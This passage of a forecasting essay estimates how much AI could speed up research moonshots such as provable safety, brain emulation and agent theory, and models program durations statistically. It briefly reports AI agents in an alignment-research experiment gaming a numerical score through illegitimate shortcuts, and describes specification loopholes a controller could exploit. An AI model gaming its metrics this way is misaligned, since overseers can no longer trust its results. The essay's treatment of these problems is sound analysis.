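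A year later AI systems were working on open research questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that mathematicians had long struggled with. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) read that as the price of each solution. Either figure is very small compared with a mathematician's salary, but Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without getting an answer.

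In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model found the solution in 88 hours and took 17 more to formalize and verify it. Hales's team took 11.6 years to formalize the sphere-packing proof, though the two proofs may differ greatly in size. The 88 hours may leave out human work, since two mathematicians who had been studying the problem allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this.

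Then, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The 372 groups equal 9% of the number of problems, but this isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and some of them are partial solutions.

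The checking has been much slower. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that it could take people years to validate all the work.

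In a provable-safety program, only computer-checked proofs would count, so the unchecked majority of results is less of a problem than it is for mathematicians. Some 300 formalized results in one release would still be a very large amount of proving by the standards of Flyspeck or seL4.

The record for software is more modest. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system called VeriStruct that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. Verifying each module is a far smaller job than verifying an operating-system kernel. But if AI had made the proving on the seL4 kernel 20 times faster, the proof and the main specification together would have taken 1.3 person-years instead of 20.3, a 15-fold saving.

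AI saves less time in a program that includes independent attacks. In ARIA's eight-week cycles, the attack and the review together take two weeks. If AI did the other six weeks' work 20 times faster, a cycle would still take 2.3 weeks, which is 3.5 times faster overall.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a system meets its specification, but somebody has to decide whether the specification expresses what people want. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

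One of Lahiri's examples is a program that should list the elements two lists have in common. An AI model wrote a formal specification requiring every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no repeats. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result. Automated tests found the omission by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them.

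The same problem can arise on a larger scale in a power grid. If the specification requires only that no line overload, a controller can satisfy it by disconnecting every customer. Engineers would notice that immediately, but they might miss a loophole that appears only in a rare combination of weather, demand and maintenance. An AI system that searches hard for a controller it can prove safe is likely to find such loopholes.

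A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier-Stokes result didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A more serious dispute concerns Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. In October, OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of a famous prize problem. The physicists reviewing the proof released its Lean code together with their own validation. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, replies that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. This objection could be right even if the proof has no errors, so people who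 understand the physics need to compare the statement that was proved with the official one.

AI can help with specifications too. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that searches for inputs on which its candidate programs disagree and has the user pick the correct output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method relies on users recognizing the right answer, which is easy when comparing two short lists but much harder when judging whether an AI adviser has harmfully influenced someone's vote.

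For a physical system, operating time also limits how much AI can shorten the program. The estimate based on HACMS was 5.5 years, including a year of real operation. If AI cut the other 4.5 years to six months, the total would be 1.5 years, or 3.7 times faster. Any time spent on the world model would be extra, and much of that time goes into finding out how the real system behaves.

### Tracing neurons and preparing tissue

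AI has already transformed one task in brain emulation. Software traces each neuron through millions of images, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find the mistakes. Google trained PATHFINDER to recognize the shapes of real neurons, using thousands of tracings that people had verified. Before joining two fragments, it scores how plausible the branches, curves and proportions of the result would be, and rejects implausible joins.

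Schons says that checking a single mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours. PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction would leave 35 million hours, or about 17,500 person-years. That is still too much work to do by hand, although Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over nearly all the checking soon.

If AI makes tracing neurons cheap, the physical work will determine how long a brain map takes. Technicians have to preserve the tissue, slice or swell it, stain it and put it under a microscope. Chemicals need time to soak in, and a microscope can collect only so much light per second. Cheap tracing also won't speed up recordings from living animals, which are further behind than the maps.

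Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the necessary skill also comes from years of laboratory work. An AI system might design a better staining method in an afternoon, but researchers would then have to try it on real tissue, wait for the result, and find out which part of the protocol had failed.

### The least time a human emulation could take

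A rough estimate from 2026 suggests that superhuman AI, starting from today's science, would take about six months to emulate a human brain in a very optimistic case, and could easily take more than 12. Its author developed the estimate with help from an AI model and doubts that emulation is worth funding, so the figures deserve some caution. The reasoning is still useful because it excludes every problem that more intelligence could plausibly fix.

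Three physical stages remain, and each has to produce results before the next is worth starting. Researchers first grow neurons in dishes and measure how they change with experience, to work out the rules of learning. They then scan and emulate at least one whole mouse to check that they are collecting the right information. They scan a human brain last, because scanning destroys it and they can't go back for a molecule they forgot to label.

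The process would divide the human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter. Each block needs four to five days of swelling, staining and imaging, most of it waiting. Scanning all the blocks in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers or equivalent robots. A three-month scan would need four times as many of each.

The six-month figure rests on several favorable assumptions:

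- Computer simulations replace most of the experiments on learning.
- Every stage works the first time.
- Somebody spends on the order of $10 billion so that the scanning can run in parallel.
- Manufacturers can quickly build thousands of microscopes that combine the best tissue preparation with the fastest optics, which laboratories have not yet done at the necessary resolution.

Estimates of how many microscopes a human scan needs vary widely. Dalrymple earlier calculated that it would take 600,000 running for ten years, equivalent to 6 million running for one. If he was closer to the truth, even a vast budget would not produce a human scan in a year.

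The number of experiments matters even more. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. At two months a round, three rounds of experiments take six months and 20 take more than three years. Simulations might replace many of those rounds, but researchers would need some real experiments to know whether to trust the simulations.

Long tests of learning would add more time even if an emulated mouse ran faster than a real one, because researchers have to compare the emulation with living mice. They could collect some of the animal data in advance, but not data about a problem they discovered only when the emulation went wrong.

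Six to 12 months is therefore best read as a minimum, counted from the day superhuman AI exists. Anyone who planned on that as the expected duration would be assuming both that such AI will exist and that they will have luck with experiments that few of the projects in this record have had.

### Stated problems and missing definitions

Agent theory needs no tissue or microscopes, so it might seem even easier to speed up than provable safety. Its researchers borrow from logic, probability and theoretical computer science, and AI has become very good at solving stated problems in those fields. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) counts 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science among the October manuscripts.

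Researchers have not yet stated many of the questions in agent theory. An AI system could propose a thousand definitions of an agent and prove theorems about each. The proof checker Lean would accept every valid proof, including those about useless definitions. Someone would still have to judge which definition, if any, captures what bacteria, people and companies have in common.

If definitions make up about 80% of the work, as Wentworth thinks they do in his example of self-copying things, AI that did the other 20% instantly would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast.

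The share could turn out to be larger. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the October questions itself, because they think the questions were too specialized or too contrary to expert opinion to have come from anyone at the company. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. AI systems can also search for cases where a proposed definition gives an absurd answer, much as the automated tests caught the empty list. That would let researchers discard bad definitions sooner.

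But experts still have to judge which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These questions also came from an established field, where people broadly agree on what a good result looks like.

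Readability also matters more for agent theory than for provable safety. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favorite problems and would have rejected it as an editor. A provable-safety program could use an unreadable proof if people understood the specification and trusted the checker. Agent theory aims at understanding, so most of the work would remain if nobody could follow a correct proof.

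*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on work without a checker, giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A different AI model had a similar outcome on one of the papers. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents could do the programming and fell short on research judgment.

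### Faster work and finished results

Millions of programmers already use AI, so software development shows how much of a speed-up in the work carries through to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%. There was no corresponding increase in downloads.

Amdahl's law suggests a rough explanation for those figures. If programmers coded 2.8 times faster but released only 1.3 times as much, coding would have accounted for about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. The estimate is crude, because the 2.8 figure, a 180% increase, is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been worthless.

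Early gains can also fade. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al.) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but only temporarily, and their code remained more complex and triggered more warnings from automated checks. A research program that builds its tools this way may be slowed later by the code it wrote quickly. The study covered an earlier generation of tools, and newer ones may be better at cleaning up code.

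The most direct evidence about alignment comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine copies of its Claude model looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using only the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, and their work cost about $18,000.

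Anthropic had chosen a problem with a clear numerical score, which most alignment problems lack. Some copies tried to raise the score with illegitimate shortcuts, so people had to inspect the methods. When Anthropic applied the best idea to one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The experiment shows that AI can search very quickly for methods that score well, but a moonshot needs methods that also work outside the test.

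### Two opposite mistakes

A forecaster who ignores AI will probably overestimate how long a moonshot takes. Suppose past projects suggest 20 years and AI makes the program 1.5 times faster. The program will take about 13 years, so the 20-year forecast will be almost 7 years too long. If the forecaster assumes that AI will make everything five times faster, they will predict 4 years, which is more than 9 years too short.

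People have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Dalrymple said that general models had improved faster than he expected, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 would have surprised many others. But an expected speed-up is also an inside view, because planners picture AI doing the steps in their plan, and projects usually run late because of steps the plan left out.

AI can make overrun ratios worse. Suppose a team plans 10 years of work and unforeseen problems add 4, for an overrun ratio of 1.4. If AI does 80% of the planned work ten times faster, the plan shrinks to 2.8 years. But the unforeseen problems may still add 4 years if they consist of failed experiments, slow hiring and missing permits. The program then takes 6.8 years, an overrun ratio of 2.4. Multiplying the new plan by the old ratio would give an estimate of only 3.9 years.

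It is safer to correct the schedule for overruns as if there were no AI, and then shorten the parts that AI can speed up. This works only if the original schedule doesn't already factor in help from AI. ARIA's tight timetable for verified software probably does, so shortening it further would count the same help twice.

The time past projects took already reflects some technological progress. The genome laboratories finished early partly because their machines kept improving, and PATHFINDER is in one sense another such improvement. Only progress beyond what past projects had should shorten the estimate.

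### A range for each kind of program

The ranges below are judgments that assume AI is about as capable as the best systems of late 2026, widely available to the researchers, and still under human direction. They also assume that AI does its share of the work ten times faster than people would. This speedup is much smaller than the mathematical results suggest and much larger than the software releases suggest.

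| Program and milestone | Share of calendar time that AI can speed up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Provable safety: verified software component | 80% to 95% | 3.6 to 6.9 times |
| Provable safety: physical control system | 40% to 70% | 1.6 to 2.7 times |
| Provable safety: limit on the harm from a highly capable AI | 20% to 50% | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
| Human brain emulation | 20% to 50% | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
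| Agent theory | 10% to 60% | 1.1 to 2.2 times |

For everything except software, the share of the work that AI speeds up matters more than the tenfold figure. If AI did half of an emulation program instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only from 1.8 to 2. If it did 95% of a software component instantly, the speed-up would rise from 6.9 to 20.

Agent theory has the widest range because nobody knows how much of the remaining work is finding definitions. The limit on harm scores low for a related reason. Its proofs may become easy, but AI has not yet shown that it can work out what the world model and the specification should contain.

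With much more capable AI, most of these figures would be higher, possibly far higher. Agent theory would speed up the most if an AI system could reliably judge definitions, because nothing physical would then limit the research. Emulation would also speed up, but researchers would still have to wait for the neurons to grow.

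## Combining the evidence into a distribution and updating it

A two-part model can combine the chance that a program ever reaches its milestone with the spread of durations if it does. Cancer statisticians use this kind of model, which *No cure for cure models* calls a mixture cure model, because some patients never relapse and the others relapse after widely varying times. For moonshots, the event is success instead of relapse, so the model estimates the share of programs that never succeed and the distribution of times to success for the rest.

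*Disease-specific survival for limited-stage small-cell lung cancer affected by statistical method* reports that the statistician Boag assumed survival times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If program durations follow the same distribution, a program is as likely to take more than twice the median duration as to take less than half of it. The distribution suits research because it excludes negative durations and has a long tail of late finishes.

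The model needs three inputs:

chance of completion by year t = p × Φ(ln(t / m) / s).

Here p is the chance that the program ever succeeds, m is its median duration if it does, and s is the spread of those durations on the log scale. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

### An illustrative case

The figures in this example are invented. A proponent says a program will take 8 years. Comparable projects took twice as long as planned, so the forecaster doubles the estimate to a median of 16 years. The forecaster also uses a spread of 0.8 and a 65% chance that the program ever succeeds.

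For year 20, ln(20 / 16) / 0.8 is 0.28, and about 61% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. Multiplying by 0.65 gives a 40% chance of completion by year 20. The same calculation gives 18% by year 10 and 57% by year 40.

The P50 is 29 years, not 16, because 16 years is the median only if the program succeeds. There is no P80, since the program has only a 65% chance of ever finishing. The most likely duration is 8.4 years, so the proponent's 8 years could be an honest estimate of that rather than of the P50.

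A forecaster can estimate the spread from past projects by dividing ln(P80 / P50) by 0.84. The nuclear projects used earlier to correct a 10-year promise gave a P50 of 14 years and a P80 of 20.4 years, so their spread is about 0.45. The log-normal curve for famous conjectures has a P50 of 67 years and a P80 of 183 years, so its spread is 1.2. A forecaster who uses a spread of 0.8 therefore assumes that the program is less predictable than a power station and more predictable than a famous conjecture.

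### Which input matters most

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others.

| Change | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 40 | P50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 40% | 57% | 29 years |
| Chance of ever succeeding 40% | 11% | 24% | 35% | None |
| Chance of ever succeeding 90% | 25% | 55% | 79% | 18 years |
| Median 8 years (no correction) | 40% | 57% | 64% | 14 years |
| Median 32 years (fourfold correction) | 5% | 18% | 40% | 58 years |
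| Spread 0.4 | 8% | 46% | 64% | 21 years |
| Spread 1.2 | 23% | 37% | 51% | 39 years |
| AI makes the program 1.5 times faster | 30% | 51% | 62% | 19 years |

The estimated chance of finishing within 10 or 20 years depends most on the median, so a funder with a near deadline should put most effort into the correction for overruns. By year 40, it depends most on the chance of ever succeeding. A wider spread makes very early and very late finishes more likely, so it raises the chance of finishing by year 10 and lowers the chance of finishing by year 40.

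The AI speed-up of 1.5 is the middle of the range suggested earlier for human brain emulation, and it allows for the steps that AI can't accelerate. It adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success by year 10 but only 5 by year 40. These figures assume that AI makes the work faster without making eventual success more likely. If AI could find an approach that people would never have found, the 65% should rise too.

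The exact shape of the curve matters less than these inputs. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a simpler curve for research whose difficulty is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, in which success is equally likely in each doubling between the lowest and highest plausible difficulty. With limits of 4 and 64 years, there are four doublings, each with a 25% chance of success if the program can succeed at all. Multiplying the cumulative chances by 0.65, the probability that it can, gives 21% by year 10, 38% by year 20 and 54% by year 40, within 4 percentage points of the log-normal figures.

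### How often long programs are abandoned

The 65% is the hardest input to support with evidence, because most lists of past projects contain only finished ones. In a discussion of his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the researcher Tom Davidson said that his list of some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress left out the many projects that failed. Even the examples he listed took more than 50 years on average to reach their milestones.

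Medical research has better data, because researchers have followed promising discoveries from the start. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) traced 101 papers from 1979 to 1983 that claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. The table shows how far the discoveries had come by October 2002.

| Milestone | Discoveries that reached it |
|---|---|
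| A published randomized trial | 27 |
| A randomized trial with favorable results | 19 |
| A license for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

After about 20 years, the success rate ranged from 1% to 27%, depending on the milestone. Some of the other discoveries may only have been delayed, but those that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom did so later. Discoveries with an author from industry reached clinical testing about eight times as fast. Industry money may have sped them up, or companies may have joined the projects that already looked best.

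The 5% license rate is probably too low an estimate of a moonshot's chance of success, since each discovery was a single idea and a program can try several. But 65% seems high. It is close to the 60% of curriculum teams that finished in Kahneman's example, and those teams were doing work that others had done before.

Forecasters also have to specify whether they are estimating the chance that a particular program succeeds or the chance that anyone does. In the calculations below, 65% is the chance that anyone who carries on the work eventually reaches the milestone. A particular program's chance is lower because its funder may stop first. With a 5% chance each year of closing for reasons unrelated to the research, the program in the example would have only a 28% chance of finishing. Another team might then take over, as others continued the worm experiments that Dalrymple left.

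### What a delay means

Suppose the program hasn't finished by year 10. The chance of this was 72% if it was eventually going to succeed, and 100% if it never was. The odds of eventual success therefore fall from 65:35 to (0.72 × 65):35, or about 47:35, which is a 57% chance.

| Years without success | Chance of eventual success | Chance of finishing in the next 10 years | Median further wait, if it succeeds |
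|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 18% | 16 years |
| 10 | 57% | 26% | 11 years |
| 20 | 42% | 19% | 12 years |
| 30 | 29% | 12% | 13 years |
| 40 | 19% | 7% | 14 years |

At year 10 the program is less likely to eventually succeed than it was at the start, but it is more likely to finish within the next decade because the early years, when success was unlikely, are over. The lower chance of eventual success still moves the P50 from 29 years after the start to 46. After about year 15, that chance is below one half, so there is no P50.

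The further wait, shown in the last column of the table, falls until around year 12 and then rises. Whether a delay should lengthen the expected wait depends on the completion rate, meaning the chance of finishing in the next year if the program hasn't finished yet. If the rate rises over time, the expected wait shrinks, as it did when the genome laboratories worked through a known number of letters. If the rate is known and constant, as in the simplest model for conjectures, the expected wait never changes. If the rate falls, the expected wait grows with each year of delay. In a log-normal distribution the rate rises and then falls, as *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) points out in a study of how long stored facts stay current.

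A delay can also lengthen the expected wait when the rate is constant but unknown. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that time passing without an answer is evidence that the rate is low. For example, a question might be equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance of an answer each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. At first, the chance of an answer in the next year is 5.5%. After 20 years without one, there is an 87% chance that the question is hard, and the chance of an answer in the next year falls to 2.2%.

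Ord shows that this can happen even if the rate is rising, as long as it rises more slowly than exponentially and the forecaster is uncertain enough about how high it is. So even if a moonshot team gets better at the work every year, outsiders may be right to expect a longer wait than they did before.

### Laplace's rule and Gott's argument

Some forecasters estimate a program's chance of success using only how long it has run without succeeding. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. If every possible mix is equally likely and the first n balls are white, the chance that the next is black is 1 / (n + 2). If each year of failure counts as a white ball, a program that has gone 10 years without success has a 1 in 12 chance of success next year and a 48% chance within the next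 10 years.

That 48% depends on the unit of time. If the forecaster counts the 10 years as one failed decade, the chance of success in the next decade is 1 in 3. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, fix this with a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After T years without success, the chance of no success in the next t years is 1 / (1 + t / T), so the chance of another 10 years without success is 50%. They warn that the formula is a poor guide when forecasters have good reason to expect a long wait and the work has just begun, as is the case for most moonshots.

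The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument, published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was 8 years old. If nothing was special about the moment of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the beginning of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end, a third as long. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

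Gott usually prefers a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. *Space Longevity* reports that this range was right for about 95% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. For a moonshot that started 10 years ago, the range is from three more months to 390 more years.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that once people know something's age, they should estimate its remaining life from whatever they know about how long such things last. He agrees with Gott that something picked at random has an even chance of being in the first half of its life, but thinks this applies only when people don't know its age. In 1999, he listed 24 dogs and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over 10 years old. Caves bet that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age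 and gave Gott 2 to 1 odds, although Gott's rule implied an even chance. Gott declined. All six dogs had died when Caves checked in 2008, and he would have won every bet.

Caves also gives an example of waiting for a success. In 1996, Gott used his rule to predict when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas assuming that each of 30 teams was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. A single win can't prove which estimate was better, but the 26% estimate was based on relevant information that Gott's rule leaves out.

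Ord's analysis explains how Gott's rule can do well on hundreds of leaders and badly on old dogs. The estimate that something will last as long again as it already has is too long as often as it is too short, when averaged over the whole lifetimes of all the things being estimated. But individual errors can be enormous, and someone who knows the usual lifespan can make much more accurate estimates.

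Laplace's rule has two more problems. First, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, which Davidson argues in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* is far too high for an ambitious technology. He instead bases the first-year chance on comparable technologies, usually putting it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Second, the rule implies that success is certain if people keep trying forever. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses this odd consequence for claims that something will always be true. Davidson avoids it by giving separate weight to the possibility that the goal is impossible, as the two-part model does.

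For a program that is unfinished after 10 years, the methods give very different chances of success in the next 10.

| Method | Chance |
|---|---|
| Gott's rule, or Sevilla and Erdil's formula | 50% |
| Laplace's rule, counting years | 48% |
| Laplace's rule, counting decades | 33% |
| Two-part model, illustrative case | 26% |
| Davidson's version, with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 | 8% |

The starting date can matter as much as the method. If agent theory began in 1943 with the attempt to define purpose, Gott's rule gives an 11% chance of success in the next 10 years. If it began in 2013, when MIRI made it a priority, the rule gives 43%. The chance rises only because the later date leaves out 70 years of failure, which makes the rule a poor way to forecast research. These rules are best kept for cases where elapsed time is the only information, and we nearly always know more than that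 about a moonshot. Caves says that watching how something develops is usually more useful than perfecting the initial estimate.

### Results that should move the estimate

An intermediate result should change the chance of success only if it is more likely in programs that succeed than in programs that fail. Suppose the leaders in the example promise their first milestone in year 3, and that half of the programs that eventually succeed reach such a milestone on time, compared with a fifth of those that never succeed. If this program reaches it on time, the chance of eventual success rises from 65% to 82%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 54%. Reaching a milestone that nearly every program reaches would hardly change the estimate.

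The timing is also evidence about the median. If the first milestone arrives in year 6, its overrun ratio is 2, which the forecaster already assumed when doubling 8 years to 16, so the median should stay at 16. A forecaster who gives the first milestone a third of the weight, on the log scale, would lower the median to about 13 years if the milestone arrived on time and raise it to about 20 if it arrived in year 12. A small weight is sensible because, as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* notes, a single sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty.

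A measured fall in cost should shorten the estimate if cost was holding back the slowest step. For example, cheaper checking of traced neurons should bring forward the date for a mouse connectome much more than for a mouse emulation. Forecasters should also give less weight to a saving extrapolated from a small sample than to one measured at full scale.

If other researchers can't reproduce a result, the forecaster should stop counting it as a success. In the example, if the program seemed to reach its first milestone on time only because of a mistake, its estimated chance of success should fall from 82% to 54%, below the original 65%, because the program actually missed the milestone. A single failed replication may itself be wrong, so the reduction should be smaller at first. It should be larger if later steps depend on the result.

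When a program quietly narrows its goal, that is evidence that it is less likely to reach the original one, since the people closest to the work may have stopped believing in it. An openly explained change, such as ARIA's move from physical systems to software, is weaker evidence.

### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count the same delay twice. A program that misses its first milestone is more likely to be unfinished at year 10, so the two pieces of evidence overlap. A forecaster who lowers the chance of success to 54% after the missed milestone should not then apply the full reduction for the program being unfinished at year 10. Similarly, if the 65% comes from a reference class that includes abandoned projects, it already includes the risk that funders give up, and adding a separate yearly chance of closure counts that risk twice.

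Another mistake is to choose the reference class after seeing the forecast it produces. If two classes seemed reasonable beforehand, the forecaster should calculate the probabilities for each and average them. In the example, overrun ratios of 1.5 and 3 would give medians of 12 and 24 years. With equal weights, the chances of completion are 18% by year 10, 37% by year 20 and 54% by year 40, close to the original figures.

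Planners also tend to treat a median as if it were a known duration. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) warns that this exaggerates how much extra effort can achieve. If the program needed exactly 16 years and had money for 15, one more year of funding would turn failure into success. With the uncertainty in the example, the chance that it finishes in its 16th year is about 2%.
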